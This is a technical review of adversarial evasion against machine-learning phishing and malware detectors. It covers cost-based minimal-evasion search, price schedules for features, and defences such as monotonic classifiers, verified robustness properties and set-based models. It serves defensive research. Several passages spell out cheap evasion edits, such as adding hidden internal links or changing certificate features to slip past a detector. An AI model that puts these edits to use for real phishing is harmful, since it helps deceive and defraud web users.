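The dataset describes a website by 30 features with the values −1 (looks like phishing), 0 (neutral) and 1 (looks legitimate). *Predicting Phishing Websites based on Self-Structuring Neural Network* (Mohammad, Thabtah and McCluskey, 2014) gives the rules for an earlier version with 17 features. The link feature is 1 if less than 20% of a page's links lead to other domains, 0 if between 20% and 50% do, and −1 if more do. The domain age feature is 1 after two years, 0 in the second year and −1 in the first.

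The attacker can only raise features, which means removing signs of phishing. Allagan and colleagues divide the features into three groups by price.

| Group | Examples | One step up | From −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | Links, form destination, certificate, dash in the domain name | 1 | 2 |
| Semi-domain | Length of registration, presence in Google's index | 3 | 6 |
| Infrastructure | Domain age, DNS record, traffic, page rank | 4 | 8 |

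One unit stands for a change that a phisher can make within a day, and four units for a change that takes several weeks. The researchers based the units on time because phishing campaigns are short, citing a finding that the median campaign lasts under 21 hours. They also use a strict set of unit values, under which no infrastructure feature can reach 1.

These scores are rough estimates of a phisher's effort. In the earlier example, 16 hidden links lowered a fake login page's share of outside links from 0.9 to 0.5, which moved the link feature from −1 to 0 and scored 1. Adding more hidden links would raise the feature to 1 and the score to 2, with hardly any more work. For domain age, the score of 8 represents weeks or months, but a new domain takes two years to reach the value 1, while a page on a hacked old website gets that value at once.

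### One page through the search

Take a detector with four of these features: links ($A$), certificate ($C$), form destination ($F$) and domain age ($D$). It computes

$$s = -1 - 3A - 2C - F - 2D$$

and flags the page if $s$ is above 0. The weights are invented. A phishing page has $A = -1$, $C = 0$, $F = -1$ and $D = -1$, so it scores 5 and the detector flags it.

The search program keeps a list of edited versions of the page and always tests the one with the lowest total cost next. If the detector still flags that version, the program adds to the list every version made by applying one more edit to it. Here it first tests the three versions that cost 1, then the ones that cost 2.

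| Edit | Price | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links to 0 | 1 | 2 | Flagged |
| Certificate to 1 | 1 | 3 | Flagged |
| Form destination to 0 | 1 | 4 | Flagged |
| Form destination to 1 | 2 | 3 | Flagged |
| Form destination to 0, certificate to 1 | 2 | 2 | Flagged |
| Form destination to 0, links to 0 | 2 | 1 | Flagged |
| Links to 0, certificate to 1 | 2 | 0 | Legitimate |
| Links to 1 | 2 | −1 | Legitimate |

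The search stops at the first version that the detector classifies as legitimate, which costs 2. This is the cheapest evasion because the program has already tested every version that costs less. Changes in domain age cost at least 4, so the program never tests them. The full upgrade would cost 8 and lower the score only to 1.

Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues (2018), in *Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees*, had already treated evasion as a search for the lowest-cost path through a graph of edited items, and applied this method to a Twitter bot detector. They explain that an ordinary attack that succeeds at a cost of 5 shows only that 5 is enough, while an exact search also shows that no lower cost is enough. The developer therefore gets a guarantee about every attacker who is limited to the listed edits and costs.

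Thirty features with three values each allow about 200 trillion combinations, but the search visits few of them when a low-cost evasion exists. If a page has 15 surface features at −1, only 15 versions cost 1 and 120 cost 2. The median search on the full set of features took 0.3 seconds. For harder cases, Kulynych and colleagues describe a faster method, A* search, which adds a lower bound on the remaining cost to the cost so far to skip versions that can't lead to the lowest-cost evasion.

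Researchers have also found exact answers for collections of decision trees without listing every possible edit. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2015) rewrites the problem as a mixed integer linear program, a set of equations and inequalities that a general-purpose solver can handle. If the solver finds no solution, no evasion exists. According to *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019), the solver can take up to an hour for a single item, which is far too slow for adversarial training.

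### Cost, survival and concentration

The *minimal evasion cost* of a detected phishing page $x$ is

$$\text{MEC}(x) = \min\{\,C(x \to x') : M(x') = \text{legitimate}\,\}$$

where $x'$ is an edited version, $M$ is the classifier and $C$ adds up the prices of the edits. Allagan and colleagues stop the search at a total of 18 and treat the cost as infinite if they have found nothing by then.

The *survival rate* at a budget $B$ is the share of detected phishing pages that an attacker with that budget can't get past the detector:

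$$S(B) = \Pr(\text{MEC}(x) > B)$$

If five pages have minimal costs of 1, 2, 2, 4 and infinity, then $S(2)$ is 2/5, or 40%. Multiplying $S(2)$ by the detection rate on clean pages gives an estimate of the detection rate under attack, as with the share $s$ for emails.

The *concentration index* shows whether attackers keep changing the same features. If $N_j$ is the number of edits to feature $j$, added up over the cheapest evasions of all pages, then

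$$\text{RCI}_k = \frac{\text{sum of the } k \text{ largest } N_j}{\text{sum of all } N_j}$$

With five edits to the links, three to the certificate, one to the form destination and one to something else, $\text{RCI}_3$ is 0.9. When two evasions are equally cheap, as in the example above, the index depends on which one the program records. The researchers repeated the calculation with ten random ways of breaking ties, and the index varied by less than 0.02.

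### Four classifiers with the same median

The dataset has 11,055 websites, 4,898 of them phishing. Allagan and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a random forest and two kinds of boosted trees, which add up many small trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. They tested accuracy on a quarter of the websites, then ran the search on 300 phishing sites that all four classifiers had detected.

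| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Median evasion cost | Edits on the top three features | Evasions that start with the same feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.7% | 2 | 96% | 85% |
| Random forest | 95.0% | 2 | 84% | 58% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 95.3% | 2 | 89% | 37% |
| XGBoost | 96.5% | 2 | 82% | 44% |

The most accurate classifier made half as many errors on clean data as the least accurate, but the median cost of evading the two was the same. For the gradient-boosted trees, the features attackers changed most were the links, the certificate and the form destination.

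The gradient-boosted trees caught 93.2% of the phishing sites before any edit. Of the pages they caught, they still detected 22% after edits within a budget of 2, and 2% after edits within a budget of 4. An attacker with a budget of 2 would therefore reduce their detection rate to about 20%.

The exact search can query the classifier without limit, which a real detector might not allow. Allagan and colleagues therefore also tried a simpler search with a limit on queries. With 50 queries per page, 30% of pages survived a budget of 2, and with 500 queries 23% did. Limiting queries protects these detectors less than it protected those in Lo Re's experiments, probably because so few edits fit within the budget.

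The classifiers differ in some ways that the median doesn't show. Costs are whole numbers, so quite different sets of costs can have a median of 2. A quarter of the pages cost 3 or more to get past the random forest and XGBoost, but not past the logistic regression or the gradient-boosted trees. When the researchers resampled the pages to estimate uncertainty, the interval for XGBoost's median ran from 2 to 3.

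The published accuracy and detection rates imply that the classifiers wrongly flagged about 2% to 5% of legitimate sites, which is far too many for a browser. A developer would have to raise the threshold for flagging a site. For any given page, a higher threshold makes evasion easier or leaves it equally difficult.

### Eight costlier features and one cheap one

Allagan and colleagues also trained the classifiers on eight features, mostly infrastructure features. XGBoost's accuracy fell from 96.5% to 90.4%, so it made almost three times as many errors. The other three classifiers lost between 5 and 6 percentage points. The median evasion cost remained 2 for all four.

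One of the eight features was the state of the certificate, which costs the attacker 1 per step to change. At least 97% of the cheapest evasions began by changing it, whichever classifier the attacker faced. The developer had given up accuracy to use features that are hard to change, but attackers changed the certificate instead.

Under the strict cost schedule, where infrastructure features can't reach 1, the median cost of successful evasions stayed at 2, but the attacker could not get 18% of pages past the random forest, 17% past the gradient-boosted trees and 19% past XGBoost. The certificate feature on these pages already had the value 1, so the attacker had no low-cost change left to make. Pages with a poor certificate remained easy to disguise. With all 30 features, the strict schedule made no page impossible to disguise, because the attacker could choose among other low-cost changes.

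The logistic regression gained nothing from the strict list, and every page could still evade it. A likely reason is that the attacker could use feature values that don't occur in the data. *PhishingWebsites* (Mohammad, McCluskey and Thabtah, 2016), a copy of the dataset on OpenML, lists three values for only eight features and two for the other 22, including domain age, DNS record and page rank. Allagan and colleagues nevertheless let the attacker move any feature to 0. In a logistic regression, moving domain age to 0 always gives the attacker half the benefit of a full upgrade, even though no website in the data has that value. A tree reacts only if the value crosses one of its thresholds.

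These impossible values probably have little effect on the main results, because the three features that attackers changed most do take three values.

### Is there a limit that no classifier can exceed?

Allagan and colleagues support their conclusion with a short proof. Let $c_{\min}$ be the price of the cheapest edit, and let $\alpha$ be the share of detected phishing pages that evade the classifier after one edit at that price. Then

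$$\Pr(\text{MEC} \le c_{\min}) \ge \alpha$$

because each of those pages has a minimal cost of at most $c_{\min}$. If $\alpha$ is at least one half, the median can't be above $c_{\min}$. The researchers call this a cost floor and infer that changing the type of classifier can't raise robustness above it, unless the developer also changes the features or their prices.

The proof is correct, but it is of little use without a measurement of $\alpha$. With all 30 features, the published value is 0.31, well below one half. The lowest edit cost is 1 and the median cost is 2, so the proposition does not explain the median. It guarantees only that 31% of the pages can evade the detector at a cost of 1. Allagan and colleagues also write that the median can't exceed the lowest cost unless the developer removes every edit at that cost, but their own result contradicts this. In their experiments, the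 proposition determines the median only for a set of seven surface features, where $\alpha$ was 0.62 and the median was 1.

More importantly, $\alpha$ depends on the classifier. Suppose a developer replaces the four-feature detector above with a rule that flags every site whose domain age isn't 1. The features and prices are unchanged, but the phishing page's cheapest evasion now has a price of 8 instead of 2, and $\alpha$ is zero because no edit at a price of 1 changes the verdict. The rule would be a poor detector because it also flags every honest site less than two years old. But it shows that the limit comes from wanting a robust detector that is also accurate, and the proposition doesn't mention accuracy.

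The results suggest that $\alpha$ varies. With all features, at least a quarter of evasions cost 1 against the logistic regression, while against each of the three tree-based classifiers at most about a quarter of pages could evade at that cost. For the eight-feature set, the published $\alpha$ is 0.28 on the ordinary price list and 0.15 on the strict one. Both lists give surface features the same prices, and nothing else costs 1, so the same classifier and pages would give the same $\alpha$ on both. The two figures must therefore come from different classifiers or different samples.

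All four classifiers had ordinary training, which rewards a model for using any feature that separates the classes, however easily an attacker can change it. It isn't surprising that they all came to rely on the links and the certificate. The experiment shows that switching between these four popular algorithms doesn't help, but it didn't test training that takes the attacker into account.

Other researchers have made evasion harder by changing how models are trained. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (2020) reports that Chen and colleagues, a different group from the one behind *PEEK*, trained trees in 2019 against the worst-case change to each item, which increased the smallest change that fools them. However, the gain can be specific to one way of measuring change. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles* describes an earlier result in which training forced attackers to change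 more features but left the model weaker against attacks that limit the total size of the changes. A developer of phishing detectors would therefore want to train against attacks measured by what each change costs a phisher.

Allagan and colleagues accept changing the features as a solution. *Mitigating Adversarial Gray-Box Attacks Against Phishing Detectors* does this with operation chains that remap the original features, although its claim of robustness covers only certain classes of attack. A developer can also keep the features that are easy for attackers to change and prevent the classifier from lowering its score because of them, which the next section examines.

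It may still be impossible for an accurate classifier built on these 30 features to resist a budget of 2. To find out, a researcher would have to train many classifiers, varying how much weight each gives to accuracy and to evasion cost, and plot the best combinations of the two. The eight-feature result is one discouraging point on such a plot, but the certificate feature makes it a poor test.

### Changing the prices

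The prices are judgements, so Allagan and colleagues varied them. Most of these tests used the gradient-boosted trees and all 30 features.

| Change | Median evasion cost | Edits on the top three features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 89% |
| Surface prices doubled | 4 | 87% |
| Surface prices tripled | 6 | 84% |
| Surface prices quadrupled | 8 | 82% |
| Infrastructure prices halved | 2 | 88% |
| Infrastructure prices doubled | 2 | 90% |
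| Certificate priced as semi-domain | 2 | 84% |
| Certificate priced as semi-domain, eight-feature set | 3 | 95% |
| Every price varied at random by up to 20% | 2 | 88% |

If the cheapest evasions change only surface features, doubling the cost of those features has to double the cost of evasion. The row for quadrupled surface costs is more informative. There, a step in the link feature costs 4, the same as a step in domain age and more than a step in registration length, which still costs 3. Yet the attacker still edited the links, the certificate and the form destination most. Low cost can't explain that choice, because these features were no longer cheap to change. The classifier must have relied on them so heavily that changing other features had too little effect.

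This weakens the researchers' view that prices, rather than the model, govern robustness. In this test both mattered, because the prices set the cost of changing the links and the classifier had learned to base its decisions on the links.

Moving the certificate into the semi-domain group raised the cost of changing it. With all features, this changed nothing, because attackers switched to other low-cost edits. With eight features, it raised the median evasion cost from 2 to 3. A developer can use this kind of calculation to find out which features to protect, and whether protecting one would help while the others remain easy to change.

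### Old data and a limited attacker

Mohammad and McCluskey (2015) donated *Phishing Websites* to a public repository in March 2015. They collected most of the dataset from two archives of reported phishing sites and from Google searches. Several of its features reflect the web of that time. Under the 2014 rules, a site scores 1 for its certificate if the issuer is on a list of trusted companies such as VeriSign and GoDaddy, 0 if the issuer is not on the list, and −1 if the site has no certificate. Traffic scores depend on Alexa's site ranking, which Amazon shut down in 2022.

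The certificate feature matters most because so much of the evasion relies on changing it. Allagan and colleagues class it as a surface feature because a phisher can get a free certificate from Let's Encrypt within a day. Let's Encrypt is not among the issuers that the 2014 rules give as examples, so if the 30-feature version kept those rules, a free certificate might raise the feature's value only to 0. Phishers today also tend to start with a certificate, since browsers warn about sites without one. A detector trained on current pages would probably give the feature less weight, and fewer of the pages it caught could then evade it by adding a certificate. A test on recent data, which the researchers recommend, is needed to find out whether other easily changed features would take its place.

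The attack changes only feature values, without building the edited pages, so it ignores the side effects of real edits. For example, to remove a dash from a registered domain name, a phisher has to register another domain, which may reset the domain's age and traffic. The true cost of some evasions may therefore be higher than calculated.

Other omissions can make the calculated cost too high. The modelled attacker can't push a feature towards its phishing value, even where that would help evade a badly trained classifier, and can't exploit the extractor's errors in reading a page. Adding these options could only lower the minimal cost or leave it unchanged, because every original evasion would remain available. Allagan and colleagues conclude from this that their results are a conservative estimate of the danger. That would follow if every listed edit were possible on a real page at the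 stated cost, but the dash in the domain name shows that some may not be.

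## Monotonic classifiers and other guarantees about the score

Hidden internal links help a phisher because ordinary training teaches a classifier that pages with many internal links are usually legitimate. A developer can keep such a feature and forbid the classifier to use it that way. In a *monotonic classifier*, the phishing score can never fall when a chosen feature rises, or never rise when it rises, whatever the page's other features are. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, a different team from the one behind *PEEK*, write the rule for a feature $j$ as

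$$\forall x, x':\quad \big[\,x_j \le x'_j \;\text{ and }\; x_i = x'_i \text{ for all } i \ne j\,\big] \;\Rightarrow\; F(x) \le F(x')$$

The classifier flags an item $x$ if its score $F(x)$ is 0 or more. If feature $j$ should raise the score, then of any two items that differ only in $j$, the one with the larger value must score at least as high. For a feature that should lower the score, such as domain age, the item with the larger value must score no higher.

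Chen and colleagues call this a global property because it holds for every possible list of features. Adversarial training offers at best a local property, which a developer can check only around particular items, usually those in the test set. Phishing pages keep changing, so a property that holds only near last year's pages may not protect against this year's. The rule also has no limit on the size of a change, so it applies whether an attacker adds 30 links or 30,000.

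### Building the rule into the model

In a linear model, the developer only has to control the signs of the weights. In *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018), Fleshman, Raff and colleagues keep every weight at zero or more by setting any that turns negative during training back to zero. This works if no feature has a negative value, which is true of counts and yes-or-no checks. If a feature should lower the score, Chen and colleagues first multiply its values by −1.

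Suppose ordinary training produces the detector

$$s = 2p + 0.3e - 0.1i - 2$$

where $p$ is 1 if the page has a password field, $e$ is the number of links to other sites and $i$ the number of internal links. The numbers are invented. A phishing page with a password field, 8 external links and 2 internal ones scores 2.2. If the phisher adds 30 internal links, the score drops to −0.8 and the detector misses the page. With the sign limit, training pushes the weight of $i$ to zero and might settle on $s = 2p + 0.3e - 3$. The page now scores 1.4 however many internal links it has.

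The limit to non-negative weights has to cover every layer of a neural network. In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) tested this on an Android malware detector. When only the last layer had non-negative weights, their strongest attack still evaded the detector every time, because added features could lower the values that reached that layer. None of their attacks succeeded when every layer had non-negative weights.

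Boosted trees add up the outputs of many trees, so the sum is monotonic if each tree is. Chen and colleagues describe how the widely used program XGBoost keeps the value on the left of each split below the value on the right, or above it for a feature that should lower the score. For example, if a split at five external links would give pages with more links a lower value, XGBoost rejects that split and looks for another.

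The program has to limit the values below each split as well as check the order at the split itself. Suppose pages with fewer than five external links get 0.1 on average and the others get 0.3, which is the right order. If a later split among the pages with fewer links gives 0.5 to those with a password field, such a page drops from 0.5 to 0.3 when it gains a fifth external link. XGBoost prevents this by using the midpoint of the two averages, here 0.2, as a ceiling for all values on the side with fewer links and a floor for all values on the other side.

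### Choosing a direction for each feature

Chen and colleagues let the score rise with a feature if higher values look more suspicious, or if lowering the feature would be expensive for an attacker. To find out which features are expensive to change on Twitter, they studied 6,125 advertisements for accounts on an underground forum. Accounts with names of at most four characters sold for $1,598 on average, compared with $298 for longer names, so they required that a longer name never lower the spam score.

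The same reasoning gives directions for phishing features.

| Feature | When it rises, the score can only | What the phisher can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Links to other sites | Rise or stay the same | Delete or disguise them |
| Internal links | Rise or stay the same | Little, if the classifier ignores the feature |
| Hidden elements | Rise or stay the same | Remove them, or hide them in a way the extractor misses |
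| Password fields | Rise or stay the same | Disguise the field |
| Domain age | Fall or stay the same | Use an older domain |
| Match between domain and brand | Fall or stay the same | Buy a look-alike name |

The constraint's direction agrees with the data for external links and domain age, since phishing pages tend to have many external links and young domains. The constraint should therefore reduce accuracy only slightly, but it also blocks little, because few phishers would want to add external links or switch to a newer domain. For internal links, the direction contradicts the data. The constraint stops phishers from lowering their score by adding internal links, but the classifier can no longer treat many internal links as a sign that a page is legitimate.

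This loss doesn't depend on the type of model. An online shop might have a customer login, 8 external links and 190 internal ones, and differ from the phishing page above only in having more internal links. A classifier whose score can't fall as internal links increase must score the shop at least as high as the phishing page, so if it flags the phishing page, it also flags the shop.

A monotonic constraint on URL length does not prevent evasion, because the phisher can shorten the address if a longer URL can only raise the score, or lengthen it if a longer URL can only lower the score. Monotonicity protects a feature only if attackers find it hard to change in one of the two directions.

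### Adding content and removing it

If a perturbation only adds content, and added content can only raise the features, a monotonic classifier can't give the perturbed page a lower score, even if the attacker knows every weight. Fleshman and colleagues report that their constraint reduced evasion of a spam filter to exactly 0% when spammers could only insert new words, as the algebra guarantees. The same guarantee would cover the invisible prose that Dalmiere and colleagues found in real phishing emails, provided the filter's features record only which words occur.

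However, a monotonic classifier's score can still fall when a suspicious feature decreases. The attacker modelled by Allagan and colleagues only removes suspicious signs, so a monotonic classifier could still miss a page after the same low-effort changes.

Removing content is harder for malware authors than for phishers, because deleting part of a program can break it. Fleshman and colleagues argue that this leaves malware authors with only options that take more effort, such as rewriting the program or packing it (compressing or encrypting the file to hide its contents). A phishing page needs its web form and some resemblance to the brand it imitates, but the phisher can rewrite almost everything else.

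Many phishing perturbations also replace content instead of adding it. Misspelling "account" as "acc0unt" removes one word and adds another, so a word-based score can fall. A phisher can choose a new URL, which can change every URL feature in either direction. Monotonicity therefore suits the source code of pages and the body of emails better than URLs.

### Counts and shares of links

Adding content can also lower a feature's value if the extractor computes a proportion. A phishing page with 8 external and 2 internal links has an external share of 0.8. If the phisher adds 30 hidden internal links, the share falls to 0.2.

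| Page | External links | External share | Rule: at least 5 external links | Rule: share of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 0.8 | Flagged | Flagged |
| With 30 hidden internal links | 8 | 0.2 | Flagged | Missed |

Both rules are monotonic, including the second, because a higher share can never change its verdict from phishing to legitimate. The phisher's edit evades the second rule by lowering the share, but it does not evade the rule on counts.

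Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, state the missing condition. Write $P \preceq P'$ if the attacker's available edits can turn $P$ into $P'$, and let $\varphi$ be the feature extractor. If

$$P \preceq P' \;\Rightarrow\; \varphi(P) \le \varphi(P')$$

and the classifier $f$ is monotonic in every feature, then $f(\varphi(P)) \le f(\varphi(P'))$, so no available edit lowers the score. Their example of a feature that breaks the condition is a histogram of the characters in a program's readable text. An attacker can't easily delete that text, but can lower the share of any character by adding text that contains other characters.

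Several phishing features do not meet this condition, including averages, ratios and the distances that Marchal and colleagues compute between the words in different parts of a page. The distances do not meet it because added words change how often each word occurs relative to the rest. A developer therefore has to check how additions affect every feature before constraining the classifier.

Replacing shares with counts can cause false positives on large legitimate pages. A newspaper's front page may have 60 external links and 300 internal ones. Its external share is 0.17, but a rule based on the count would flag it. Removing hidden links before computing the share avoids these false positives, but a phisher can still lower the share by adding visible internal links at the bottom of the page.

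### Guarantees for features without a safe direction

Besides monotonicity, Chen and colleagues define four global properties, some of which can protect features like URL length. *Stability* limits how much one feature can matter:

$$x_i = x'_i \text{ for all } i \ne j \;\Rightarrow\; |F(x) - F(x')| \le c$$

The attacker may set feature $j$ to any value, but the score can't move by more than $c$.

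*High confidence* protects items that the classifier is nearly sure about. Let $J$ be the set of low-cost features and $g$ the function that turns the score into a probability. Then

$$x_i = x'_i \text{ for all } i \notin J \;\text{ and }\; g(F(x)) \ge \delta \;\Rightarrow\; F(x') \ge 0$$

With $\delta = 0.98$ and the usual logistic function for $g$, this protection applies to scores of at least $\ln(0.98/0.02)$, or about 3.9. The property holds if changes to low-cost features can never lower the score by more than 3.9. URL length could then still decide a borderline case, but shortening the URL couldn't make the classifier accept a page it had rated 98% likely to be phishing.

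*Redundancy* divides the low-cost features into groups and requires that an attacker change at least one feature in every group before a confident detection can fail. The last property, *small neighbourhood*, resembles the small perturbations in Mądry's training but applies to every possible item:

$$\max_i \frac{|x_i - x'_i|}{\sigma_i} \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; |F(x) - F(x')| \le c\,\varepsilon$$

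Dividing by $\sigma_i$, the standard deviation of feature $i$, puts features with different ranges on one scale.

### Verifier, counterexample, repair

XGBoost's check on splits works only for monotonicity, so Chen and colleagues built a training method for all five properties. Their classifier is a list of rules, and each rule has a value that counts towards the score if the rule's conditions hold. A decision tree is a special case, with one rule for each leaf.

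They illustrate the method with a detector of cryptojacking, in which a website secretly uses visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency. It uses two features: whether the site runs WebAssembly, a fast kind of program code, and how many background threads it starts. More threads should never lower the score. Training repeats these steps:

1. A booster adds a tree to the model to improve accuracy, without regard to the property.
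2. A verifier searches for two sites that break the property. It writes every condition in the rules as a variable that is 0 or 1 and passes the problem to a solver for integer linear programs. If the solver proves that no such pair exists, the property holds for all inputs.
3. Otherwise, the solver returns a counterexample. In the illustration, both sites use WebAssembly, but the one with three threads scores lower than the one with one thread.
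4. The trainer repairs the model. If the rules that apply to the site with one thread add up to $R_1$ and those for the other site to $R_2$, it adds the constraint $R_1 \le R_2$ and retrains for one pass over the data under all the constraints collected so far.
5. The verifier checks the new model. Once it finds no counterexample, the booster adds the next tree.

Sites that trigger the same rules get the same score, so one repair fixes many cases. The program reports failure if the constraints contradict each other, but Chen and colleagues obtained a classifier for every combination they tried.

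Adversarial training also searches for counterexamples, but it stops without proving that none remain. For comparison, the researchers trained neural networks on attacks designed to break each property. On spam URLs, a later attack found a violation in each of these networks.

Median training time with proof was 29 hours for spam accounts and three days for spam URLs, compared with one minute for an ordinary XGBoost model. Three days would be acceptable for a developer who retrains every week, but too slow for one who needs to respond to a new trick the same afternoon.

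### Results on Twitter spam

In the test closest to phishing, the classifiers labeled URLs posted on Twitter as spam or legitimate, using a dataset of 422,672 data points. Most of the 25 features describe the chain of redirects behind a link. The researchers treated four as easy for an attacker to change: the numbers of mentions, hashtags and tweets, and the percentage of tweets containing a URL.

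| Classifier | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, no constraint | 99.0% | 1.5% |
| XGBoost, monotonic | 99.4% | 1.7% |
| Linear model, non-negative weights | 93.2% | 18.6% |
| Neural network, non-negative weights | 98.0% | 6.9% |
| Rule list, monotonic | 96.3% | 3.5% |
| Rule list, stability | 92.9% | 3.3% |
| Rule list, high confidence | 97.6% | 5.4% |
| Rule list, small neighbourhood | 97.1% | 2.8% |

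Monotonic XGBoost lost almost no performance and beat the researchers' own monotonic model on both measures. A developer who needs only monotonicity can therefore skip the verifier.

This result is little evidence of how much performance a detector would lose by constraining a feature like internal links. Chen and colleagues applied monotonicity to seven features that measure how much spammers reuse the same servers and redirects. They chose the direction of each constraint from the data, so the constraints mostly matched what the model would have learned anyway. They also class these features as hard for a single attacker to change. None of the four low-cost features had a monotonic constraint.

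The high-confidence model protects the low-cost features, but it raised 3.6 times as many false alarms on legitimate URLs. Constraining the model still worked clearly better than deleting those features. The constrained model caught 97.6% of the spam URLs, while a tree model of the same size caught 79.9% using only the high-cost features.

But the high-confidence guarantee covers only attackers who change just one of the four easily changed features. A spammer can change the number of hashtags and mentions in the same tweet. If each change can lower the score by up to 3.9, four changes could lower it by as much as 15.6, far more than enough to reverse a confident detection.

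The researchers trained a classifier with all the properties together for Twitter spam accounts, using 40,000 accounts and 15 features, but not for spam URLs. The classifier with all five properties caught 81.6% of the spam accounts, compared with 87.0% for unconstrained XGBoost, so it missed about two fifths more spam accounts than XGBoost did. Its false positive rate was 2.4%, which is 0.1 percentage points higher. This is a moderate loss in detection for five proven guarantees.

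The five guarantees still leave room for evasion. The stability constant for spam accounts was 8, so an account that scores 3, too low for the high-confidence guarantee, could drop to −5 when one low-cost feature changes. That would take the estimated probability of spam from 95% to less than 1%. The redundancy guarantee covered any two of four groups of features, so it doesn't protect against a spammer who changes one feature in each of two groups, such as the number of tweets and the share of tweets with links. A developer could choose stricter constants but would probably lose more accuracy.

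### What monotonic malware detectors lose

Researchers have studied monotonic classifiers much more in malware detection, where attackers often add harmless code to a malicious program. Herzog and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which Incer and colleagues trained monotonic boosted trees on Windows programs. The detection rate fell by about 13%, which Incer and colleagues regarded as the trade-off for security.

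Herzog and colleagues measured the loss in detection performance again on 224,965 Android apps from 2021 to 2024. They trained each detector on the first year's apps, updated it every month with 400 newly labelled apps, and reported results for the last 30 months. An attacker who knew the model could add up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps. The table gives the F1 score on unperturbed apps.

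| Type of detector | Ordinary version | Monotonic version | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 30.5 | 23.6 | 23% |
| Boosted trees | 38.1 | 23.9 | 37% |
| Neural network | 37.5 | 13.1 | 65% |
| MalSets, the researchers' own | 48.1 | 38.4 | 20% |

The attack evaded every ordinary version at least 96% of the time and never evaded a monotonic one. The F1 scores are low throughout, probably because only about a tenth of the apps were malware and new apps kept differing from the training data.

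MalSets treats an app as a set $S$ of short text labels, one for each permission, function call and so on. A network converts each label $s$ into a list of numbers $\phi(s)$, and the detector keeps the largest number in each position:

$$r_j(S) = \max_{s \in S}\, \phi_j(s)$$

The score is a weighted sum of the $r_j$ with non-negative weights. Adding labels can't lower a maximum, so it can't lower the score. The network $\phi$ needs no constraint, so the model is more flexible than one with non-negative weights in every layer.

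Taking the maximum also helps with large legitimate apps. If a monotonic model sums its evidence instead, many weak signs can make a large, harmless app look malicious. When Herzog and colleagues replaced the maximum with a sum, F1 fell from 38.4 to 36.3.

They got a larger gain from reading every label instead of a fixed list of 10,000. A monotonic detector can't separate a malicious app from a harmless one that has all of the malicious app's visible features, just as the detector above couldn't separate the shop from the phishing page. Such a harmless app seems to have existed for 32% of the malware with the fixed list and for 3% with all labels. More detailed features therefore reduce how much detection is lost by making a detector monotonic.

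MalSets has by far the best F1 score of the monotonic detectors. But its relative loss is close to that of the plain linear model, so much of its lead comes from a higher starting score. Herzog and colleagues say that removing malicious features without breaking the program is still an open problem, and they excluded it from their attacks.

The design should suit the HTML of a web page, where each link, form or script could be one item in the set. Adding thirty hidden links to the phisher's own site wouldn't mask a form that sends passwords elsewhere, because the form's numbers would still count towards every maximum. Nobody appears to have tried this on phishing pages.

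### The features matter more than the constraint

Gimenez and colleagues ran eight automated attacks on 200 malicious Windows programs that each detector had caught. They compared a standard set of several thousand features with 40 features they chose because an attacker without the source code can hardly lower their values. AUC is the chance that a random malicious program scores higher than a random harmless one.

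| Boosted trees | AUC | Programs still caught after all attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard features, no constraint | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Standard features, monotonic | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| 40 selected features, no constraint | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| 40 selected features, monotonic | 76.2% | 100% |

On the standard features, the monotonic constraint lowered accuracy and didn't help against the attacks. Many of these features, such as the share of external links, fall when an attacker adds content. On the selected features, the constraint raised the survival rate from 99% to 100% but lowered AUC by 16 points. The unconstrained model on the selected features is the better detector for most purposes, unless the operator needs the guarantee.

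Gimenez and colleagues also proved that every robust detector can be written as a monotonic detector on transformed features. A detector is robust if no available edit can turn its verdict from malicious to harmless. The verdict itself can serve as the new feature, with 1 for malicious and 0 for harmless. No available edit can lower this feature from 1 to 0, and the rule "flag the item if the feature is 1" is monotonic. Their proof uses the score instead of the verdict, which requires the slightly stronger assumption that edits never lower the score.

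The argument doesn't depend on malware, so it applies to phishing as well. Considering only monotonic classifiers therefore doesn't rule out any robust detector, as long as the developer is free to change the features. But the proof starts from a detector that is already robust, so it doesn't help the developer find those features.

To find them, Gimenez and colleagues built ERDALT, a neural network that learns from examples of attacks. Let $\delta$ be the change that one edit makes to the features. The first layer, $L$, is linear and learns to satisfy $L(\delta) \ge 0$ for every known edit, and the remaining layers are monotonic. If the attacker combines several edits, their effects add up:

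$$L(\varphi(P')) - L(\varphi(P)) = \sum_k L(\delta_k) \ge 0$$

so the score can't fall. Suppose an attacker replaces one Windows function with another that does the same job. One count falls by 1 and the other rises by 1. The first layer can learn to use the sum of the two counts, which doesn't change. A phishing detector could similarly add up all the ways of hiding an element, so that switching from one to another gains nothing.

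The proof assumes that each edit always changes the features by the same amount and that the developer knows all the edits. With 1,033 example attacks for training, ERDALT caught 96.0% of the attacked programs, with an AUC of 93.0%. An ordinary network caught 82.0%, with an AUC of 91.6%. A network with only the monotonic layers did worse than the ordinary one on both measures. Tree-based detectors with adversarial training resisted about as many attacks as ERDALT, and a random forest trained this way reached an AUC of 97.6%. The test attacks came from the same tool as the training examples, so the comparison favours methods that learn from examples.

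### How little phishing evidence there is

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that trains a monotonic classifier on phishing pages, URLs or emails and then attacks it. The nearest evidence comes from Google's former phishing filter in Chrome, which wasn't monotonic because some of its rules had negative weights. Lei and colleagues evaded the filter, and according to Herzog and colleagues, Liang and colleagues had already done so by adding features associated with legitimate pages.

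Lei and colleagues propose deleting some rules, which is a small step towards monotonicity. Suppose the words "careers" and "press" together trigger one negative rule and "careers" alone triggers another. An attacker who adds both words lowers the score twice, so Lei and colleagues advise deleting the shorter rule. They also advise deleting rules whose features no other rule uses, because an attacker can add the features of such a negative rule without triggering any rule that raises the score.

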